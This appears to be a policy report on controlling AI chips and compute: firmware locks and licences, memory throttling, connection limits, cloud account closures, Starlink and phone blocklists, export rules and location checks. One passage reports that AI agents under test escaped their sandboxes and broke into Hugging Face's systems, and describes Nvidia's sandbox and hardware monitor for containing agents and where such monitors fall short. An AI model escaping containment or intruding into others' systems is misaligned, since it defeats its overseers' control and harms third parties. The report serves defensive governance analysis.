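Petrie's security blocks are meant to force the holder to alter chips one at a time, which is the more expensive approach. The design mainly aims to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from using at least 10,000 chips without authorisation. Stopping a government that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* agrees that altering thousands of chips individually would be uneconomic even for a very capable government. It gives more weight to the risk that a government might secretly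 introduce a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect the whole production run. A stolen signing key would be just as useful to an attacker. The argument from expense is therefore convincing for physical attacks on individual chips, but not for a weakness that all the chips share.

Another reply is that tampering need only be detectable. International nuclear inspectors rely on this principle, because they can't physically prevent a country from misusing its reactors but can often find evidence that it has. The same approach could work for AI chips covered by a treaty, or for chips sold to customers who agreed to inspections in return for permission to buy. It does much less about smuggling, because inspectors can't check a smuggled chip for signs of tampering if the country where it ends up doesn't let them in.

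*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a more modest case for firmware locks. It accepts that the locks won't be perfectly secure but argues that they should reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, while export controls remain in place. This case is easier to defend, since a lock that stops 80% of smuggled chips from working is clearly better than no lock, all else being equal.

However, the introduction of locks could lead to looser export controls. CNAS hopes that on-chip controls would let the United States narrow its export restrictions, and Petrie suggests that chipmakers might accept a licence system in exchange for being allowed to sell to customers who are now off limits. Suppose that smugglers divert 10,000 chips under the present rules and that a lock would disable 80% of them, leaving 2,000 in use. If the government trusted the lock enough to allow far more sales,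 and diversion rose to 60,000 chips, the same lock would leave 12,000 in use. It is therefore safe to add an imperfect lock to existing export controls, but risky to replace them with one. O'Gara and colleagues say that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before relaxing the controls.

### The chips already in use

New circuits can't be added to chips that have already been sold, so chips with the new circuits need time to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* allows four years for enough of them to do so, on top of the 18 months to four years that CNAS estimated for development. The total is five and a half to eight years after companies start serious work.

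Old chips quickly become a small share of total computing power because companies are buying new ones so fast. Emberson and Owen, whose work Petrie cites, found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide about 44% of the total after one year, 19% after two and less than 4% after four. These figures assume that nobody retires an old chip, so the real share could fall faster. It could also fall more slowly if the boom in data centres ended.

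Whether a shrinking share is good enough depends on what the off-switch is for. If the purpose is to control who can train the most advanced models, old chips will soon matter little, since the computation needed for those models has been growing severalfold each year. If the purpose is to keep a particular dangerous ability from people who would misuse it, old chips remain a problem, because their total computing power hardly changes while better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Smugglers would also have a reason to seek out older chips, much as some phone thieves seem to have turned to models without a lock.

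A firmware update could add the licence check to some of these chips sooner. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install it, or that owners who refused could lose their warranty or easier access to future purchases. Owners would then use attestation to prove that a chip had the new firmware and could not revert to the old version. This would protect against later theft or resale, because a chip that a law-abiding company had updated would keep the licence check after it left the company's hands. The update wouldn't reach chips that smugglers had already obtained, since their holders have no warranty to lose and no reason to install it.

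Chips made elsewhere could also remain outside the system. An off-switch requirement works best while a few allied countries make all the most advanced chips, and China is spending heavily to make its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found widely differing estimates of China's progress, from generations behind in crucial equipment to nearly level with recent Western chips. If the more optimistic estimates are right and a hardware off-switch takes eight years to develop and spread, the buyers it was meant to control could by then no longer need the chips that contain it.

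## Disabling a whole device and limiting only AI work

Most off-switches proposed for AI chips are *general* controls, which stop a device regardless of what it is doing. An *AI-specific* control acts only on certain computations, AI models or *agents* (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and lets the device's other work continue.

The difference matters because GPUs do many jobs. Suppose the same type of GPU builds images in a hospital scanner, runs a weather model and, in a cluster of thousands, trains a language model. A government that wanted to stop only the training could use a general off-switch, refusing to renew the licences of the cluster's chips while renewing the hospital's and the weather service's. A general switch can be quite precise if the government knows where each chip is. But if a cloud company runs the weather model and the training on the same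 machines, stopping the training would also stop the forecasts. And if the licence issuer broke down for long enough, the scanner would stop too, whereas a fault in an AI-specific control should have little effect on the hospital.

That assumes the control can distinguish the three jobs, which is hard because all three may involve AI. Many newer scanners use neural networks to sharpen their images, and the European weather centre ECMWF has run an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional one since February 2025. A government that wanted to limit "AI work" would probably mean only the largest or most dangerous kinds, and a single chip can't easily detect either.

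### Slowing the memory that language models depend on

*Throttling* means slowing a device, or one kind of work on it, instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, July 2026) proposes circuits that would slow language models on a GPU much more than other programs. The paper is mainly about AI models that have broad access to the computer they run on and could interfere with any software restraint, rather than about smuggling. Ma and colleagues consider a complete shutdown too drastic for many such cases because it would also stop the chip's harmless work, and because people may want to act before they are sure that the model is dangerous.

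A GPU can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. The data passes from the main memory to a *cache*, a smaller and faster store that the whole chip shares, and then to a small local memory in each processing core. Ma and colleagues compared ten possible controls on this system and chose four: shrinking the shared cache, delaying requests to it, limiting how often it responds, and limiting how much of the local memory a core can reach at once.

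The effect of each control depends on whether the language model is processing a prompt or generating a reply. The model first processes the whole prompt, handling many words at once, and then generates its reply one small piece at a time. The table shows how much speed fell at each control's strictest setting, which cut capacity to an eighth of normal or made the delay eight times as long.

| Control | Fall in speed when reading the prompt | Fall in speed when writing the reply |
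|---|---|---|
| Shrink the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay requests to the cache | 3% | 80% |
| Limit how often the cache replies | 66% | 19% |
| Limit access to local memory | 63% | 17% |

An 80% drop in speed makes the work take five times as long. Shrinking the cache slows reading because the data the chip keeps reusing no longer fits. A delay barely affects reading, because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits, but it slows writing more because the chip has much less to do then. None of the four controls slows both phases severely, so an authority would need at least two of them to do that. Estimates for three complete models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, showed the same pattern.

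Ma and colleagues also tried the controls on six programs that don't involve language models, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics. The three controls on the shared cache slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. The control on local memory slowed only one of them, a program that repeatedly updates every point on a three-dimensional grid from the values around it. Conventional weather models do the same kind of calculation, so this control might be a poor choice for a machine that also runs weather forecasts. Switching off some of the chip's cores, the most obvious way to slow it, slowed nearly every program.

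The researchers rejected the most powerful control, which was to slow the clock of the chip's internal network. This cut speed by 87% in the reading phase and 59% in the writing phase, so it came closer than any of the four chosen controls to working on both, but it was also less selective.

Each control needs no more than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, which is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The slowest of the three controls timed in the reading phase took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, or less than 60 microseconds at the speed of the chip in the study. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.

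All the figures for slowing come from simulations of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, running language models that were already trained. Ma and colleagues expect newer chips to behave similarly because those chips depend on the same kinds of memory. They did not simulate training, so nobody knows how much the controls would slow the cluster in the example. Training, like the reading phase, requires the chip to handle a lot of data at once, so the controls that slow reading would probably have some effect on training too.

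The controls slow everything on the chip, and language models slow down most because they depend most on the affected parts. The design can't recognise AI work, so it needs a separate trigger to turn the controls on. Ma and colleagues suggest two options. One is a detector on the chip, which would require better methods of working out what an AI model is doing. The other is a signed message from a trusted authority, which an opponent could try to block like any other stop command. They also assume that nobody can alter the circuits, so the design doesn't address a holder who could do so in a laboratory.

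The controls would have limited use against smuggling even if they worked perfectly. A holder whose chips ran at a fifth of their normal speed could compensate by using five times as many. RAND's licensing scheme, which would cut a chip to 1% of its performance, would require a hundred times as many. A fivefold slowdown would be more useful for giving people time to investigate an agent that is behaving suspiciously, which is one of the uses Ma and colleagues have in mind.

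### Limits on connections and on total computation

The AI work that worries governments most is also unusually large, so a control could limit work by its size instead. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a realistic sustained rate for an H100 during training, one chip would take about 7,900 years to reach that threshold, a thousand chips would take almost eight years, and 100,000 would take about 29 days.

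The chips in a training cluster have to exchange data constantly. A rule that let no more than 1,000 of them work together would therefore make it impractical to train a model that needs many more, at least until chips became much faster, while smaller projects could carry on as before. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could help a regulator verify how a cluster is put together and, if the risks justified it, limit how many chips can be connected. Encryption would also help the cluster's owner by making it harder to steal a model during training.

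A hospital scanner with a few GPUs would never reach the limit. A weather service that used several thousand connected GPUs would need an exemption, because the limit depends on the number of chips, not on what they calculate. The limit would also do little to stop people from running a dangerous model once it had been trained, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Metering sorts work by the amount of computation it uses. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware that could report how much computation a developer used for training, in a form that outsiders could verify without seeing the developer's secrets. Metering is a form of observation, and it becomes a control only when someone adds a rule, such as requiring a licence for training that uses more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

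A meter on one chip can't apply that rule by itself. If 100,000 chips share the training equally, each performs 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about as many as it could perform in a month of other heavy work. A regulator would have to establish which chips had worked together and add up their readings, so it would also need to know how the cluster is connected.

Both methods separate large projects from small ones, but not AI from other computing. Sorting by size may be closer to what governments need. O'Gara and colleagues want rules to focus on the few developers at the forefront of AI, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more, because regulating start-ups and academic researchers would be harder and less useful.

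### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest precedent for slowing one kind of work on a GPU comes from gaming. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could then earn by doing large numbers of repetitive calculations. Nvidia wanted gamers to get the gaming cards and miners to buy a separate line of processors. In February it announced that the software for a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the card's mining speed, without affecting games. In May it extended the limiter to new versions of three higher-priced cards.

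By mid-2022, miners could bypass the limiter and use the restricted cards at full speed. Ethereum stopped relying on mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose, and Nvidia removed it from its software the following month.

The episode shows that a chipmaker can sell a processor designed to do one job badly, and that customers will still buy it for other jobs. But it also suggests that such limits may be hard to enforce on AI chips. Ethereum miners all ran essentially the same published calculation, so Nvidia knew exactly what to look for, whereas AI developers rewrite their software all the time. Large mining businesses also owned thousands of similar cards, so it was worth paying to get past the limiter, and the same would be true for a company with thousands of restricted AI chips. However, Nvidia was protecting a sales strategy, and it might have invested more in a limiter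 that protected national security.

Chipmakers may also have commercial reasons to limit AI work. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI models, against the company's terms of service. This can be cheaper than buying data-centre chips or help a buyer avoid export controls. A limiter could let Nvidia enforce its terms, although the mining episode suggests that buyers with enough at stake would try to remove it.

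### Nvidia's "kill switch" for AI agents

In September 2026 Nvidia launched OpenShell and Sentry, two products that restrict AI agents. They let a company quarantine its own agents, but they do not let Nvidia or a government disable a customer's chips. The headline on Lacsina's report called the system a hardware "kill switch", although Lacsina explained in the article that it was not a universal off-switch for AI.

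Nvidia introduced them after several agents had escaped from test environments. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026). In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) compares the danger to that of early websites, which could run harmful code on a visitor's computer. Browsers became safer when they began to isolate each page instead of trusting it, and Nvidia wants to isolate agents in the same way.

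OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to files and other programs. An agent starts with no permissions. According to NVIDIA's technical description (NVIDIA, 2026), a supervisor program outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request against a set of rules and controls the agent's access to passwords and other credentials. Another component checks that these rules don't grant more permissions than the organisation allows.

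Sentry adds a second layer on separate hardware. An agent usually consists of a program that carries out actions and a language model, often on another machine, that decides what the program should do next. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how Sentry runs on a networking processor called BlueField-4, which sits on the only path between the program and the model. Sentry reads the messages between them and inspects the memory of the environment in which the agent runs. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can isolate it within milliseconds. The agent can't switch Sentry off, because Sentry doesn't run on the agent's processor.

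Isolating an agent leaves the GPUs working and lets other agents carry on. The company that runs the agent cuts off its access to its model and tools, which is closer to refusing service than to disabling a device. This reading fits Nvidia's descriptions, in which the organisation sets the limits on permissions, and a report in The Straits Times that users set the rules for what their agents can access. The products are consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches in its chips because the customer chooses to install the products.

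This also makes them a poor precedent for controlling an unwilling holder. Sentry protects a company from a program that can't reach the networking processor, but a smuggler owns all of the hardware and has no reason to install Sentry.

It is unclear whether Sentry will contain the most capable agents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told reporters that from what the company knew, the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face. That is plausible if the agents would have had to use a connection that Sentry was monitoring and break a written rule. But the environments they escaped from were also supposed to be secure, and a monitor on separate hardware can't enforce a rule that the operator forgot to write. Nvidia announced on December 1, 2026 that companies including IBM, Databricks and Palantir had adopted OpenShell, which suggests demand for the software layer but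 doesn't show how well Sentry works.

### What selective control costs

The table shows how four controls would affect the scanner, a conventional weather model and the training cluster if the authority applied each control to all three, as it might by accident or because it didn't know which was which.

| Control | Hospital scanner | Weather model | AI training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| General off-switch | Stops | Stops | Stops |
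| Memory throttling | Probably slows a little | May slow a lot, depending on the control | Probably slows several times over |
| Limit of 1,000 connected chips | No effect | Needs an exemption if it uses more than 1,000 chips | Can't train the largest models in a reasonable time |
| Licence for training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No effect | No effect, unless the meter mistakes years of forecasts for one project | Needs a licence |

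Of the four controls, only a general switch would certainly stop the cluster, and using it requires no information about the cluster's work. The other three do less damage when misapplied, but applying any of them well requires more information.

Recognising the work directly would need the most information, and even a low error rate would affect many people. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time and checks a million chips, of which 100,000 are doing forbidden AI work. It would wrongly slow 9,000 chips and miss 1,000 of the forbidden ones. The number missed would probably grow, because people doing forbidden work have a reason to make it look ordinary.

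AI work also changes even when nobody is trying to hide it. Developers used to train models mostly with 32-bit numbers and later moved to 16-bit and 8-bit numbers to save time, so a meter that counted only one format would soon have missed much of the work. Developers now also use much of their training computation to have models generate answers and learn from the results, and at the chip level, generating those answers looks much like serving customers.

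A definition of AI work fixed in a chip's circuits could therefore be out of date before most of the chips were installed. An authority could instead update the definition through firmware, much as the flexHEG proposal would let it update a chip's rules. But whoever controlled the updates could also widen the definition to cover any kind of work, so the control would in effect be a general switch.

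Selective controls can also intrude more on privacy. A switch that disables the whole device can work without any information about what a customer is computing, but a control that depends on the type or amount of work has to collect some. O'Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could expose companies' trade secrets or help governments carry out surveillance.

A simpler way to spare other users is to limit which chips have a switch. If only the most powerful data-centre chips had one, most scanners would never be at risk, since they can use less powerful GPUs. Scientific supercomputers and shared cloud machines would still be affected, and for them a control that limits only AI work would be worth having even if it were somewhat weaker. Such a control would be much less useful for smuggled chips, because the authority wants those to stop all work.

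## Control through software, cloud accounts and networks

An authority can sometimes stop people from using a device without changing the device. A network operator can refuse to connect it, or a cloud company can close the account of the customer who rents it. Companies and governments already use these methods, which also work on hardware sold years ago. Their main weakness is that they have little effect on someone who has the device and can use it without outside services.

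### Phones that carriers refuse to connect

Every mobile phone has a 15-digit identity number, the IMEI, which it sends to the network when it connects. When an owner reports a theft, the carrier can add this number to a *blocklist*, a list of devices barred from connecting, and share it with other carriers. The carriers then block the phone, even if the thief puts in a new SIM card.

India runs one of the largest national schemes for blocking lost and stolen phones. Owners report a missing phone to a government service, Sanchar Saathi, and the country's carriers block it. Unlike Find My, the service doesn't require owners to turn anything on before they lose the phone. If someone later puts a SIM card into a blocked phone, the system can alert the police. By the start of December 2025, according to government figures, the service had blocked more than 3.7 million phones and helped owners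 recover more than 700,000, or about one for every five blocked. These figures don't show whether the scheme deterred any thefts.

A national blocklist blocks a phone only on that country's networks. In October 2025 London's Metropolitan Police said it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones from Britain to China in a year. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, runs an international blocklist, but carriers choose whether to use it and many in China do not. A phone blocked by every British carrier may therefore work normally in Shenzhen. Activation Lock does not have this gap, because an iPhone has to contact Apple during setup in any country.

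A blocklist for AI chips would have the same problem, but worse. Phone thieves send phones abroad partly to escape the blocklist, whereas a diverted AI chip is usually bound from the start for a country outside the authority's control.

### Starlink terminals near scam compounds

SpaceX runs the whole network for Starlink, its satellite internet service, and a Starlink terminal can't use any other network. If SpaceX refuses to connect a terminal, the terminal is useless everywhere, so blocking it doesn't depend on carriers in different countries agreeing to share a list of blocked devices.

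SpaceX used this power in Myanmar, where criminal gangs run compounds along the Thai border and force trafficked workers to defraud people online. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity and internet access to several compounds, and Starlink reportedly replaced the lost internet connections, according to The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* (2025). That October SpaceX executive Lauren Dreyer announced that the company had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam centres. In the same week Myanmar's military said it had seized 30 terminals in a raid on KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, as Arab News' *SpaceX says ‘disabled’ 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* (2025) reports. SpaceX had disabled more than 80 times as many terminals remotely.

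The cut-off was incomplete, though. Two months later Kinetz (2025), in *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams*, reported for the Associated Press that at least two of the roughly 30 compounds on the border were still using Starlink. A worker held at one compound said that three terminals had stopped working after SpaceX's announcement, but a fourth still worked. SpaceX did not reply when the Associated Press gave it the locations of both compounds, so it is unclear whether the company had overlooked these terminals or left them on deliberately.

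SpaceX could easily have overlooked the scammers' terminals, because a blocklist works only on devices that someone has identified. The company had to decide which terminals in the area belonged to scammers, and any it missed stayed connected by default.

It is also hard to tell how much the cut-off reduced fraud. The military was raiding and demolishing parts of KK Park at about the same time, and Kinetz found that many of the displaced workers had moved to other compounds or countries.

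### A list of permitted terminals in Ukraine

In Ukraine, SpaceX blocked every Starlink terminal that was not on an allowlist. Starlink has never been officially sold in Russia, but reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals imported through other countries and registered to front men. Kolomychenko explains in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026) that Ukraine and SpaceX acted after Russia began attaching terminals to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front.

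Ukraine asked law-abiding Starlink users to register their terminals. This was easier than blocking the others, because a smuggled terminal looks like any other on the network, so a blocklist would have been hard to compile. A rule based on location wouldn't have worked, since both armies were using Starlink along the same front. Soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, a military system, and businesses through Diia, a government website. *Countering russian drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) says applicants gave the terminal's identity number and, where they had them, the number on its box and their Starlink account number.

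On February 5, 2026, SpaceX cut off unregistered Starlink terminals, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute. SpaceX also began shutting down terminals that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour, so that even a registered terminal would be of little use on a fast drone.

Ukraine's army alone had acquired hundreds of thousands of terminals, so a mistake in the list could have seriously harmed its own side. An adviser to the defence minister said the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had registered in time. Some users had to wait, because the first list covered terminals submitted by the end of February 3, according to the Ministry of Defence's *How to complete Starlink verification* (2026), and officials initially updated it only once a day.

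The cut-off seems to have hurt Russian forces, at least briefly. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said it had disrupted Russian communications and led to fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The source had an obvious interest in saying so, but OSW also reports that Russian units had to rely mainly on traditional communications for several days.

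Russia then began to adapt. By February 9, four days after the cut-off, it was sending large numbers of terminals for its own satellites to the front, according to the Ukrainian adviser. Russians also tried to recruit Ukrainian citizens to register smuggled Starlink terminals. Kolomychenko expected communications to slow and drone video to become less reliable, but did not expect Russian command to collapse.

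Russia's response suggests that refusing service works best when the service has no good substitute. Russian satellites are slower than Starlink but still useful. An AI developer who loses access to one cloud company may find another that is just as good.

An allowlist also leaves the permitted users dependent on whoever runs the network. On October 14, 2026, SpaceX restricted terminals that Ukrainian troops were using at the front, without warning, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). The restriction was a speed limit of 100 miles an hour, which disrupted several drone missions, according to NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) states that the White House asked for the limit, but Katola's *New Starlink restrictions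 disrupt Ukrainian drone missions* (2026) reports this only as an activist's suggestion.

A blocklist, like a stop command, leaves a device working until someone acts against it, while an allowlist, like an operating licence, keeps a device off unless someone has approved it. Allowlists block more of the devices the authority wants to stop, but they also cut off any innocent user who fails to register.

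### Closing a customer's account

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them. Customers send work over the internet to chips in the cloud company's data center, so the company can stop it by suspending the customer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as "currently deployable", and cloud companies do it routinely.

In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated, and in September it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. It announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The company said its investigation had relied on its own business records and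 had not looked at the customer's data.

In this case, Microsoft withdrew particular services from one customer, and its chips went on working for everyone else. An off-switch in the chips could not have been that selective, because cloud customers share the hardware. But *The Guardian* also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, in which case Microsoft's decision would only inconvenience it.

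AI companies can likewise stop a customer from using their models. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped selling access to any company more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, including China. It had found that Chinese companies could get around its earlier restrictions through subsidiaries in other countries.

This method works only while the model stays on the company's servers. A developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets anyone run a copy on their own chips and can't take the copies back. Likewise, if a customer trains a model on rented chips and downloads it, closing the account prevents further training but doesn't affect the downloaded model.

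A cloud company also has to know who its customers are. A customer it has turned away could return under another name or spread the work across several companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals to make cloud companies check who owns and runs each large customer, as banks must, but calls coordination between companies difficult. A single company can't see how many hours of computing its competitors have sold to one of its customers.

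### A licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese companies

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from renting chips to customers in countries where exporting the chips themselves would require a licence.

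A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. According to BIS (2026), it should keep people from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

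The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than the developers of the largest models.

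Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes several features that make it harder to avoid:

- Data centres count as one if their operator has linked them so that they share work and data as a single system.
- The rule still applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after it has received the chips, even if whoever has the chips by then took no part in the original sale.
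- Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule does not cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it classes as having a higher risk of diversion, but companies with US headquarters are exempt if the shipments are reported.

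The rule relies on data-centre operators to refuse the customers, and gives the US government no way to turn off a chip or close an account. An operator that keeps serving them without a licence could "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words, and would then struggle to buy more chips. This is a serious threat to a growing cloud company that wants each new generation of Nvidia's hardware, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it needs or can buy them from smugglers.

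A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would then have 7,000 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. That could be enough to run models for many users. It would be less useful for training a single large model, because that would require connecting the data centres, which would probably make them count as one.

It is too early to say how well the rule works, and it may have a drawback. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia depends on a supplier that can cut it off within minutes. If the rule leads the company to buy smuggled or Chinese chips instead, the United States loses that control. But rented chips are just as useful as smuggled ones until somebody closes the account, and the customer keeps any model it has trained by then. The rule makes more sense as a way to limit Chinese companies' computing power than as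 a way to preserve the ability to stop them in an emergency.

### Measuring how far away a chip can be

Before a government can act against a diverted chip, someone has to find out that it has moved. *Location verification* is any method of checking roughly where a chip is, whether or not the method can also disable it. The best-developed method for AI chips measures how quickly they reply to a message.

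A trusted server at a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, and the message had to go to the chip and back, so the chip's distance from the landmark has an upper limit:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

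Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip 10 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the signal can cover at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. It could be in Malaysia, Indonesia or part of Thailand.

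The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These all lengthen the round trip, so the formula overestimates the distance. Several landmarks narrow down the area, because the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

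The holder can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light would allow. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, and can clear an honest holder, as long as nobody has copied the chip's secret key. A slow reply is weak evidence and can't by itself prove that the chip has been smuggled. If the reply in the example had taken 20 milliseconds, the chip might have been in China, or in Singapore on a busy network.

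*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software system for verifying chips' locations would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. H100s already contain protected hardware that could sign the chips' replies to these servers. The review rates the software version as "near-term", ahead of hardware off-switches, but says that a version built to resist serious tampering would need more research.

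The authority still has to decide what to do when a chip replies slowly or not at all. It could send an inspector or refuse to sell the owner more chips. Brass and Aarne also describe "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. Region locking would turn the location check into an operating licence, so the chip would need all the tamper protection that a licence requires. The Chip Security Act calls only for the location check.

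### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. It introduced the service in December 2025 as optional software and made it generally available at no charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The service monitors the health of large groups of GPUs and checks them for tampering, so operators have a reason to install it even if they don't care about export controls. It also lets operators prove which chips they have and where those chips are.

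On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for non-US *neoclouds* (companies that mainly rent out GPUs). The service had been largely voluntary until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that BIS uses the service's records in its audits and that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a small share of the chips in use, since a single leading AI developer may have that many.

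Fleet Intelligence monitors chips but doesn't disable them. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia has 1,000 chips that report regularly, and 100 of them stop reporting. The chips may have broken down, or the company may have sold them to a smuggler. Nvidia or BIS could ask to see them, and the company would have to produce them or explain where they had gone. The service would show investigators where to look, which is valuable when BIS has far more data centres to check than it has inspectors.

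However, the 100 missing chips would still work, and whoever bought them would have no reason to install Fleet Intelligence. The requirement also does not apply to companies that buy chips for their own use, unless Nvidia extends it. Nvidia presumably has power over the neoclouds because they want to buy more of its chips. The US government's power under the new licence rule likewise comes from buyers wanting more chips.

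TechPowerUp reports that the service will also help Nvidia apply the remote-access rule worldwide, but it can help with only part of that job. A location check can confirm that a chip is in the Malaysian data centre where it should be, but the rule depends on who is using the chip. A Chinese company could be using it remotely, and an auditor needs the data centre's customer records to find out.

### Hardware, software and network controls compared

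The table compares three places to put a control. "Hardware" means an operating licence that the chip checks, as in the proposals described earlier. "Software" means a program that a server's owner installs, such as one that reports the location of the server's chips or lets an administrator lock the server. "Network or cloud" means refusing a connection or closing an account.

| | Hardware | Software | Network or cloud |
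|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to the remaining length of the licence | Minutes, if the server is online | Minutes |
| Reach after diversion | Continues until the holder defeats the check | Ends when the holder removes the program | Ends if the holder can do without the connection |
| Use on existing chips | Only through a firmware update that the owner installs | Yes | Yes |
| Selectivity | Usually the whole chip | A server, a user or a program | A customer, a service or a device |
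| Dependence on the holder's cooperation | Low, if the chip resists tampering | High | Low for rented chips, high for privately owned ones |
| Harm if it fails | Could stop very large numbers of chips, including those of law-abiding owners | Mostly limited to servers that run the program | Cuts off customers by mistake, but usually easy to reverse |

Hardware control is the slowest of the three to take effect because a chip keeps running until its licence expires, whereas a cloud company can stop a customer's work immediately by closing the account.

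Software provides the weakest control. It can help a company control its own servers, or help an honest neocloud that is required to prove where its chips are, but an owner who wants to escape it can erase the server. On laptops, firmware that reinstalls Absolute's agent makes escape harder, but that control depends partly on hardware.

How well network and cloud controls work depends mostly on who holds the chips. They are the best of the three kinds of control for rented chips, because the cloud company holds the hardware. The cloud company must cooperate, but it is a known business that could lose its licence if it refuses. The same controls do very little for chips in a private data centre.

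A stolen phone is much easier to control through a network, because it loses most of its value in a country where every carrier refuses to connect it.

AI chips, by contrast, can train a model on a private network. The holder can bring in training data on hard drives and take the finished model out the same way. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

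Even if the holder connects the chips to the internet, the provider can't identify them, because a GPU doesn't send it an identity number as a phone does to its carrier. The provider sees only traffic from a router, which could be serving a thousand smuggled chips or an ordinary office. A blocklist of chips would require a new system for identifying them to the network, and providers wouldn't use it in a country whose government welcomed the chips.

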